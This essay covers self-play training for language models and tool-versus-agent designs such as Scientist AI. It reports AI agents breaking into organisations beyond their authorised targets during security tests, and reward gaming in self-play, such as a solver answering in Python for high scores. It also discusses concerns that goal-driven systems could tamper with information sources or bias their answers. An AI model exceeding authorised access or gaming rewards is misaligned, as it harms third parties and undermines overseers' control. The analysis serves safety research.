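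A bad move in these games wastes only a turn, but agents that act on real systems can do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI later paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In a later test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

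## Models that write their own training problems

As a language model improves, there are more practice problems that it solves every time it tries them, so someone has to find harder ones. AlphaZero never ran out of suitable practice because its opponent improved along with it. Researchers have tried to get the same effect with language models by having one copy of a model write problems for another copy to solve.

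In each round, one copy of the model, usually called the proposer, writes a problem, and a second copy, the solver, attempts it several times. The two are often a single network that gets different instructions for each role. A checker marks the attempts, and training rewards the solver for correct answers.

The right reward for the proposer is less obvious. If it earned a point whenever the solver succeeded, it could keep posing trivial problems such as 1 + 1, and if it earned a point whenever the solver failed, it could write problems that have no solution. The solver would learn nothing in either case, because all its attempts would get the same mark.

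Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, reward the proposer with the share of attempts that fail, but give it nothing if they all fail. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts, each with a chance p of success. The proposer's expected reward is then

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Proposer's expected reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 25% | 0.65 |
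| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

With eight attempts, the proposer does best if it writes problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

### Absolute Zero

The problems in *Absolute Zero* are about short Python programs. The solver may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The system runs each proposed program in Python to get the correct output, and rejects programs that crash or give different results on two runs. People supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. But the starting models had already learned from human text and code in pretraining, so the "zero data" in the paper's subtitle applies only to the training after that.

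This training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

Zhao and colleagues report that their best model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size, which had practised on 57,000 mathematics problems that people had collected. But their model started from the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, while the earlier one started from the plain version. When Absolute Zero also started from the plain version, it scored 46.8, compared with 48.6 for the model trained on human problems. Human problems also gave a slightly better result with Llama-3.1-8B. So self-written problems came close to human ones in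 these comparisons, but the claim that they are better depends partly on the starting model.

Training the proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the plain model reached 45.4, four-fifths of the full improvement. The proposer normally sees earlier problems and is told to write something different. Removing those problems lowered the score to 43.8. In these runs, variety mattered more than training the proposer to aim at the right difficulty.

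Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined the same method independently. The proposer's problems did get harder during training. A different reward, highest for problems the solver gets right half the time, lowered accuracy by 2%. The trained models did better than the original ones with few attempts per problem and somewhat worse with many, though the second difference wasn't statistically significant. So practice mostly made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. Chae and colleagues tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

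### When no program can check the answer

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to score answers that Python can't check, such as answers to "How should I prepare for a job interview?" A reward model is a network that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. The experiments, led by researchers at Meta, used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as both proposer and solver. In the simplest version, the solver is trained to get a high score, and the proposer is trained to write requests on which the solver's average score is low.

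GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, and the trained model won 40.1% of the comparisons. This is an improvement even though it is below 50%, because ties were possible and the original model would win only a third of comparisons with itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions reached a win rate of 40.9%.

In some experiments, the game eventually degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, which got high scores but didn't help the imaginary user. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a second score to both players' rewards, for which the original model gives up to seven points for qualities such as a clear request and a useful answer. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely, and the win rate was 40.6%.

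The method was more useful as a second stage after the ordinary reinforcement learning, where it raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%. The version without the quality score lowered it slightly. Most of the gain was on open-ended conversation, and results on another set of typical chatbot requests got worse. The training used no new instructions, but the reward model reflected human preferences, so the system still depended on human data.

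### AlphaProof

Mathematics has a more reliable checker, because a program can verify every step of a proof written in the formal language Lean. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by searching for proofs that pass this check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as inspired by AlphaZero.

People have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language. According to DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the paper, the developers used a language model to translate about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then had to find the proofs itself. A mistranslated statement is still a valid exercise if it is true, because Lean checks the proof against the statement as written.

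AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems, a result Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal. According to Nature Asia (2025), the developers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

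AlphaProof is good evidence that a learner with a formal checker doesn't need human solutions to most of its practice problems. It's weaker evidence that a model can decide what to practise, because its training set was based on a million problems that people had chosen to pose.

### What happens over many rounds

Systems that invent their own problems often improve fast and then stall. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) notes reports of several systems collapsing after a few rounds, as the proposer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable problems. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes another failure, in which the problems look varied but keep requiring the same reasoning skills. Some systems enforce variety only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat the same kinds of problem across rounds.

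Even with a perfect checker, a proposer can learn to write problems that are hard but may not be useful practice. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example using the proof checker Lean. The goal was to solve as many of 3,323 fixed problems as possible. For each unsolved problem, a proposer wrote a simpler, related one for the solver to practise on. When the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, it learned to write long, convoluted statements. By the end, more than 80% of them claimed that at least one of several things was true. Such a statement can be hard because the solver has to find which alternative it can prove, and practising on it may not help with the original problem.

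Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the guide, which scores each new problem for its relevance to the unsolved problem and for how simply it is stated. They multiply this score by the difficulty reward, so a problem must do well on both. The solver and proposer started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and trained for 200 rounds, much longer than in earlier work. In fewer than 80 rounds, the system solved more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning would ever solve, judging by a curve fitted to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning. The system's estimated ceiling was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

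The 7-billion-parameter model also solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters, but it had eight attempts at each problem in every round, or 1,600 in all, while the larger model had only four. This makes the comparison less fair than the one with ordinary reinforcement learning.

When Bailey and colleagues stopped training the proposer, the solver soon learned all it could from the proposer's problems. In *Absolute Zero*, leaving the proposer untrained had reduced performance only slightly, but those runs were shorter, and the proposer kept changing anyway because it shared its parameters with the solver. The guide also relied on some human judgment, because the researchers had read problems from a long test run, identified their flaws and instructed the guide to give such problems low scores.

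### Self-play from random parameters

All these systems started from models that had already learned from human data. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead started with two small networks with random parameters. One, the generator, writes programs in a minimal language in which every string of instructions runs without errors. Each program prints a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The other network, the learner, trains to predict each byte from the ones before it, as a language model predicts the next token. The researchers then tested the learner on text, images, music and other real data that neither network had trained on.

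Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that the learner found hard to predict. But one instruction in their language reads a random byte and another prints it, so the generator could write a short loop that produces endless noise and would always earn a high reward. This is the noisy-television problem again, except that here the generator can create the source of noise itself.

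Their solution is to reward a program if learning from it would continue what the learner has recently been learning. The gradient gᵢ measures how the learner's loss on the program's output would change if parameter i rose slightly. Let Δᵢ be the change in that parameter since the halfway point of training so far. The generator's reward is

|Σ Pᵢ gᵢ Δᵢ|,

where Pᵢ is a scaling factor that the training algorithm already uses for each parameter.

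In a hypothetical example that ignores scaling factors, a learner has two parameters. Since the halfway point, the first has risen by 3 and the second has not changed.

| Program's output | Gradient | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A new pattern related to recent ones | (−2, 1) | 6 |
| A pattern the learner has mastered | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Noise | (0, 4) | 0 |

In a real network, noise would rarely give exactly zero, but its gradients have no consistent relation to the direction the learner has been moving in. Over many rounds, the updates from noise mostly cancel out, while those from useful patterns accumulate.

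Rewarding a more direct measure of learning progress, the drop in the learner's loss on a program's output after an update, worked much worse. The loss on text was 7.40 bits per byte, compared with 5.34 for the gradient reward, and the results varied widely between runs.

### How much the choice of programs helped

To test whether choosing programs mattered, Cowsik and colleagues trained learners on programs from a fixed distribution. These programs used the same language, but a random process picked each instruction, regardless of the learner. In another test, they kept the generator but shuffled its rewards, so that each program received the reward earned by another program chosen at random. The table gives the losses in bits per byte for learners with a million parameters. Guessing all 256 values with equal probability would give a loss of 8 bits per byte.

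| Test data | Fixed distribution | Shuffled rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Audio (8-bit) | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

The learner trained on the fixed distribution learned very little about text. On DNA, its loss was about what it would get by guessing uniformly among the eight symbols in the data. Its losses also fell much more slowly with additional compute than they did with the trained generator.

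But shuffled rewards, which carried no information about which programs suited the learner, still kept about three-quarters of the advantage over the fixed distribution on text, and about a third on photographs. The system also replays old programs and makes small changes to saved ones, picking them evenly from groups with different lengths and depths of loops. This may favour structured output even when the rewards are meaningless. The comparison with the fixed distribution therefore shows the benefit of the whole system, which is larger than the benefit of matching programs to the learner's progress.

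The generator found patterns that random search would take far longer to find. Within 512 rounds, it wrote programs that print Fibonacci-like and geometric sequences. Cowsik and colleagues found neither kind among 164 million random programs, the equivalent of about 160,000 rounds. They also saved programs from different stages of training and used them to train new learners, which had no influence on which programs they received. The new learners did better when the collections included later programs. So a passive learner can benefit from data that a generator developed for another learner.

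### Comparison with natural data

Cowsik and colleagues fitted their results with the curve L = E + AC^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the compute and E is the level at which the loss would stop falling. A larger exponent α means that the loss approaches E faster as compute increases. For text, α was 0.123, compared with 0.048 to 0.099 in published studies. At 0.123, ten times as much compute removes about 25% of the loss above E, while at 0.048 it removes 10%. The exponent was also higher than published ones for audio (0.26 compared with 0.12 to 0.14), but lower for C source code (0.116 compared with 0.17).

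The self-play learner approaches a higher final loss, so its higher exponent doesn't make it a better model. Its 5.34 bits per byte on text is poor, since a model using only how common each character is in English would need roughly 4.5 to 5 bits. The published exponents also come from studies with different models and methods.

The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by the average loss on text and DNA, though neither network trained on them. This could have made the results on those two types of data look better, and DNA has by far the largest exponent (0.435 compared with 0.01 to 0.06). It is less likely to explain the improvement on music and photographs. The researchers chose settings for the fixed-distribution learners in the same way, so this hardly affects the comparison with them. No model had more than 25 million parameters.

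Self-play also made later training on natural data faster. For audio, the loss levelled off after 320 million tokens when training started from the self-play learner, compared with 496 million when it started from random parameters. For photographs, it levelled off after 421 million tokens instead of 588 million. By then, the difference in loss between the two starting points had narrowed considerably. These figures exclude the compute used for self-play. If the self-play learner had been trained on the full 34 billion tokens of self-play, it would have to be reused for about 200 such training runs to save as much compute as its own training took, and for more if the generator's compute were included.

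### What a model can't learn from its own problems

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by separating two kinds of information in natural data. Universal structure, such as copying, counting and nesting, appears in many kinds of data. Contingent information is specific to one world or dataset, such as the spelling of a word or the height of a mountain. They propose that the loss follows

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ,

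where N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information available to it and D_u is the amount of universal structure. The exponents and constants in each term are separate. Self-play can increase D_u but not D_c, so the third term stops the loss from falling as far as it would with natural data. This is a possible explanation of the scaling curves rather than something the experiments establish.

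A model can still discover facts that nobody has written down if they follow from rules it already has. Every theorem in Lean follows from axioms and definitions, and a search can find a proof that no person has seen. But practice with programs or proofs would not show whether the gardener's bacterium helps roots grow, because both answers are consistent with logic.

In Language Self-Play, for example, the proposer asked after 1,000 rounds for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres with only a 12-litre scuba tank of air. The solver answered that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, but it is about 11 times. Another network can correct such an error only if it has already learned the right figure. Kuba and colleagues accept that human knowledge of the physical world limits their system, and suggest that AI with a body could eventually collect its own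 observations.

Developers can also supply facts from outside. In *Evolve on Graph* (2026), the proposer explores a knowledge graph (a database that links people, places and other things) and turns chains of links into questions. It might ask which river flows through the city where a certain composer was born. The solver can then practise finding and combining facts without anyone writing questions. But if the graph has the wrong birthplace for the composer, the system will reward the solver for naming the wrong river.

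## Whether the advantage requires an agent

Even if learners that choose their own data learn faster, the argument against tool AI still depends on tools being unable to get the same benefit. Otherwise, the faster learning gives developers no reason to prefer agents. An active learner chooses which data it gets next, but it doesn't have to fetch the data itself.

A developer who wants the benefit without an agent could have a fixed rule choose the queries, or have people run experiments for a model that never acts. The developer could also train a system by letting it act, then use it only to answer questions.

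### A rule that values only information

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a way to score experiments for someone who wants "to gain knowledge about the world" rather than to make a decision. Let θ be the unknown fact, y the result of the experiment and H the entropy in bits. The score is

H(θ) − average over y of H(θ | y),

or the amount of uncertainty that the result will remove on average.

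Suppose the gardener thinks there is a 50% chance that the bacterium affects the roots, a 25% chance that the roots affect the bacterium, and a 25% chance that moisture affects both. Her uncertainty is 1.5 bits. The table assumes that each experiment uses enough pots to give a clear result.

| Experiment | What the result would show | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Observe more pots | Nothing, since all three explanations predict the same data | 0 bits |
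| Set the amount of bacterium | Whether the bacterium affects the roots | 1 bit |
| Trim the roots | Whether the roots affect the bacterium | 0.81 bits |
| Change the moisture | Whether moisture affects both | 0.81 bits |

The rule therefore selects the second experiment. If the roots don't respond, the two remaining explanations are equally likely, and either trimming the roots or changing the moisture would then give a full bit of information and settle the question. A short program could do these calculations. It would be an active learner, because each choice depends on earlier results, but it would have no goal for the garden. It would score an experiment the same whichever explanation the gardener hopes is true. BALD, one of the rules for choosing photographs to label, estimates this same score.

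### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose combining such a rule with human experimenters. Their design, Scientist AI, has a world model that generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, affordances (the ways a system can act on the world) and goal-directedness (preferring some states of the world to others). Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would output only probabilities, and its training would give it no goals.

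It would do research in a cycle:

1. The system works out how probable each competing theory is, given the data so far.
2. It proposes experiments that would probably reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right.
3. People carry out or simulate the experiments.
4. The results join the dataset, and the cycle starts again.

There are too many possible experiments to score each one, so Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to propose informative experiments more often than uninformative ones. The training would use simulated results, so no one would have to run real experiments for it. The system picks a candidate experiment, samples a theory according to its current probability, and samples an outcome that the theory predicts. A second network learns from many such examples to estimate how informative an experiment is, and its estimates train the generator. The estimates can be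 misleading if the right theory isn't among those the world model generates.

An open-ended search for information can also turn up harmful experiments. Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI itself to screen out dangerous or unethical proposals. They also warn that a system designing experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information, and they suggest excluding experiments that involve such tampering. The gardener's program doesn't have this problem because she wrote its list of four experiments herself.

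In a follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) respond to the objection that competitive AI has to run experiments, ask questions and adapt as it goes. They agree that something has to do these things, but argue that it can be people, or ordinary code that people can inspect, rather than the part that makes the predictions. The predictor can even forecast the effects of its own answers, but developers must not train it on what happened after it gave them, or choose between versions of it on that basis.

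This rule is central to the safety argument of Bengio and colleagues, who group all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training multiplies that share in any group. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate R or C directly, but they argue that C is likely to be small if training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Feedback from those effects would undermine the argument, so they deliberately exclude this kind of on-policy data.

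Neither paper tests a working system, so it's unknown how fast a Scientist AI would learn. The 2025 paper says that researchers have tried its proposed methods only on short theories in particular domains, and the follow-up sets requirements for processing the training data without giving a complete algorithm.

### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler's 2019 account of comprehensive AI services makes a similar separation in a different way. It describes general ability as the combined product of many systems, with no single agent in charge. Each system performs a limited task, and developing new systems is one of those tasks. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) classes both Drexler's proposal and Scientist AI as "bounded services", which plan, forecast and check while people keep control of what happens. In the garden, one service could rank the experiments and another could analyse the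 results, without either handling the pots.

The paper also lists the weaknesses of this arrangement. A service can still influence events by persuading people, its advice can be badly calibrated, and people may rely on it too much. Bad calibration is more likely if the service has learned only from records of what others did, because it has little evidence of how well its own suggestions work.

### Training by acting and answering afterwards

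The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, and experts later used its analysis. It was an agent in a simulated game while it played, but it is a tool when it only evaluates moves for a person. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* similarly distinguishes how developers train a language model from how they connect it to the world.

A system trained as an agent and then used as a tool keeps everything it learned from exploration and self-play. But developers still have to build the agent and let it act during training. This is harmless in backgammon but riskier on real computer systems, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

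Removing a system's ability to act also doesn't remove any goals it acquired in training. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out that a system that only answers questions still affects the world through its users, so if it had goals of its own, it could choose answers that serve them. The researchers therefore want to avoid reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes altogether, rather than train an agent and then remove its ability to act.

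On-policy data doesn't always require an agent either. A language model can practise on its own answers to maths problems, marked by a program, without affecting anything outside the computer. But a kart driver learns to get back to the middle of the track only if something drives the kart off course. When the skill is acting, the learner or someone following its instructions has to act. The premise that the advantage requires an agent is then nearly true by definition, but it matters less to someone who wants a tool for answering questions.

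### Queries that pay off later

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that seeking out information as an agent is the best way to do science, so Bengio's team would always be behind laboratories that let their AI explore. The post adds that a system can't find the correct causal model without either taking actions or making causal assumptions. This is a problem for a system that only observes, but Scientist AI would receive the results of experiments, from which a passive learner can draw causal conclusions.

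The claim about speed is harder to dismiss, partly because a simple rule for choosing experiments can miss the best plan. Suppose one of 16 buried pipes is leaking, and each is equally likely to be the one. A gardener can dig up one pipe a day. Or she can spend a day installing valves, which tells her nothing about the leak but lets her test one group of pipes, of any size, each day after that to see whether the leak is among them.

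Digging up a pipe gives 0.34 bits of information on average, and installing valves gives none. If she always picks the action that gives the most information at the next step, she will dig every day and have a 31% chance of finding the leak within five days. If she installs the valves first, four tests narrow the 16 pipes to 8, 4, 2 and then 1, so she is certain to find the leak by the fifth day.

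Looking two days ahead is enough to find the better plan, because installing valves and then running one test gives 1 bit, while digging up two pipes gives 0.67. This calculation doesn't require an agent. A program could print the plan for the gardener to carry out, just as Google Maps plans a whole route without driving it. The Scientist AI papers describe scoring an experiment by the information that experiment itself provides, but a developer could enter "install valves, then run four tests" as a single experiment, provided someone had thought of that combination.

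Longer plans are harder to find. With ten possible experiments and two possible results for each, a planner has to consider up to 3.2 million sequences for a five-step plan and about 10 trillion for a ten-step plan. Developers would probably train a network to choose the steps, rewarding it for the total information it collects in simulated experiments. Such a network would optimize an objective over many steps and learn to assign value to things that are useful only for what they make possible later. Valves are one example, and money or access to more equipment could be others. So the better a tool gets at planning research, the more its recommendations may resemble those of an agent, even if people carry them out.

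This objection applies to experiments and especially to exploration. In the combination lock, repeating presses already known to be correct gives no information, so a one-step rule would not choose them and would never get back to the first unfamiliar step. The objection matters less for saving labels, because every photograph in the pool is available from the start.

### The time that approval takes

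If people have to approve each experiment, learning takes longer. If approval takes up a share s of each cycle, removing it makes the cycle at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. In Gwern's example of the trading program, s is one half, so the speed can at most double.

| Experiment | Time without approval | Time for approval | Share s | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing roots in pots | 6 weeks | 1 day | 2% | 1.02 times |
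| Laboratory test by hand | 9 hours | 1 hour | 10% | 1.1 times |
| The same test by robot | 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 2 times |
| Running a short program | 1 second | 1 minute | 98% | 61 times |

An agent would be hardly any faster for the gardener, but approval takes up a larger share of the time as the other steps get faster. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes systems that generate hypotheses, design experiments, run them in an automated laboratory and use the results to start again. In such a laboratory, having a person check every experiment could become the slowest step.

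People can save time by approving a hundred experiments together, but the learner then can't use the first result to choose the second experiment. If they instead approve a range in advance, such as any dose below a safe limit, the learner can still use each result to choose the next experiment within that range. Karnofsky's proposal for a predetermined set of safe queries would work this way.

Approving individual actions is impractical in self-play. At one move per second, a person would need about 31 years to approve every move in AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games, assuming 200 moves per game. Approving the simulator once makes more sense, since a bad move in a simulated game harms nobody. In labelling, approval adds little work because people have to look at each example anyway. In all these cases, approval makes learning take longer but doesn't increase the number of labels or experiments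 the learner needs, unless people approve them in batches.

Approval also has to be more than a formality. *Tools want to become agents* argues that people who consult a tool often and always follow its advice have indirectly made it an agent. If the gardener approves every proposal without reading it, approval adds almost no delay but also provides almost no protection.

### When the world changes

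A system that developers have stopped training can't adjust when the facts change. Suppose the glue manufacturer changes its recipe, and the temperature limit falls from 60 degrees to 50. A model trained on the old glue will still predict that the new glue holds at 55.

Developers can retrain the model, and the follow-up paper by Bengio and colleagues allows them to add later observations to the dataset for the next training run. If the recipe changes once a year and the developers retrain every month, the model is out of date for about half a month per change, or 4% of the time, plus training time. If the recipe changes every week, the model is nearly always out of date.

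Users can also include new facts in their questions, such as a recent failure at 55 degrees, so the model can take them into account without retraining. But in their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn against automating this, because feeding Scientist AI's answers and new observations back into its next query could turn it into an agent. If a person decides what to include each time, the system again has to wait for human approval.

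This objection is strongest where prices, opponents or equipment keep changing. KataGo's attackers, for instance, could train against a copy that never adapted to them. The objection is weakest for fixed rules, such as those of Go or Lean. It applies only to frozen systems, though, and a tool need not be frozen. A weather model could update every hour from instruments that other people installed, without having to act.

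When a tool is updated frequently, its training data can still include the effects of its own answers. If a traffic model forecasts a jam, drivers may avoid the road, and the next dataset will show it empty. Bengio and colleagues would accept that record as an ordinary observation, as long as developers don't choose the model's next version based on the traffic its forecasts produce.
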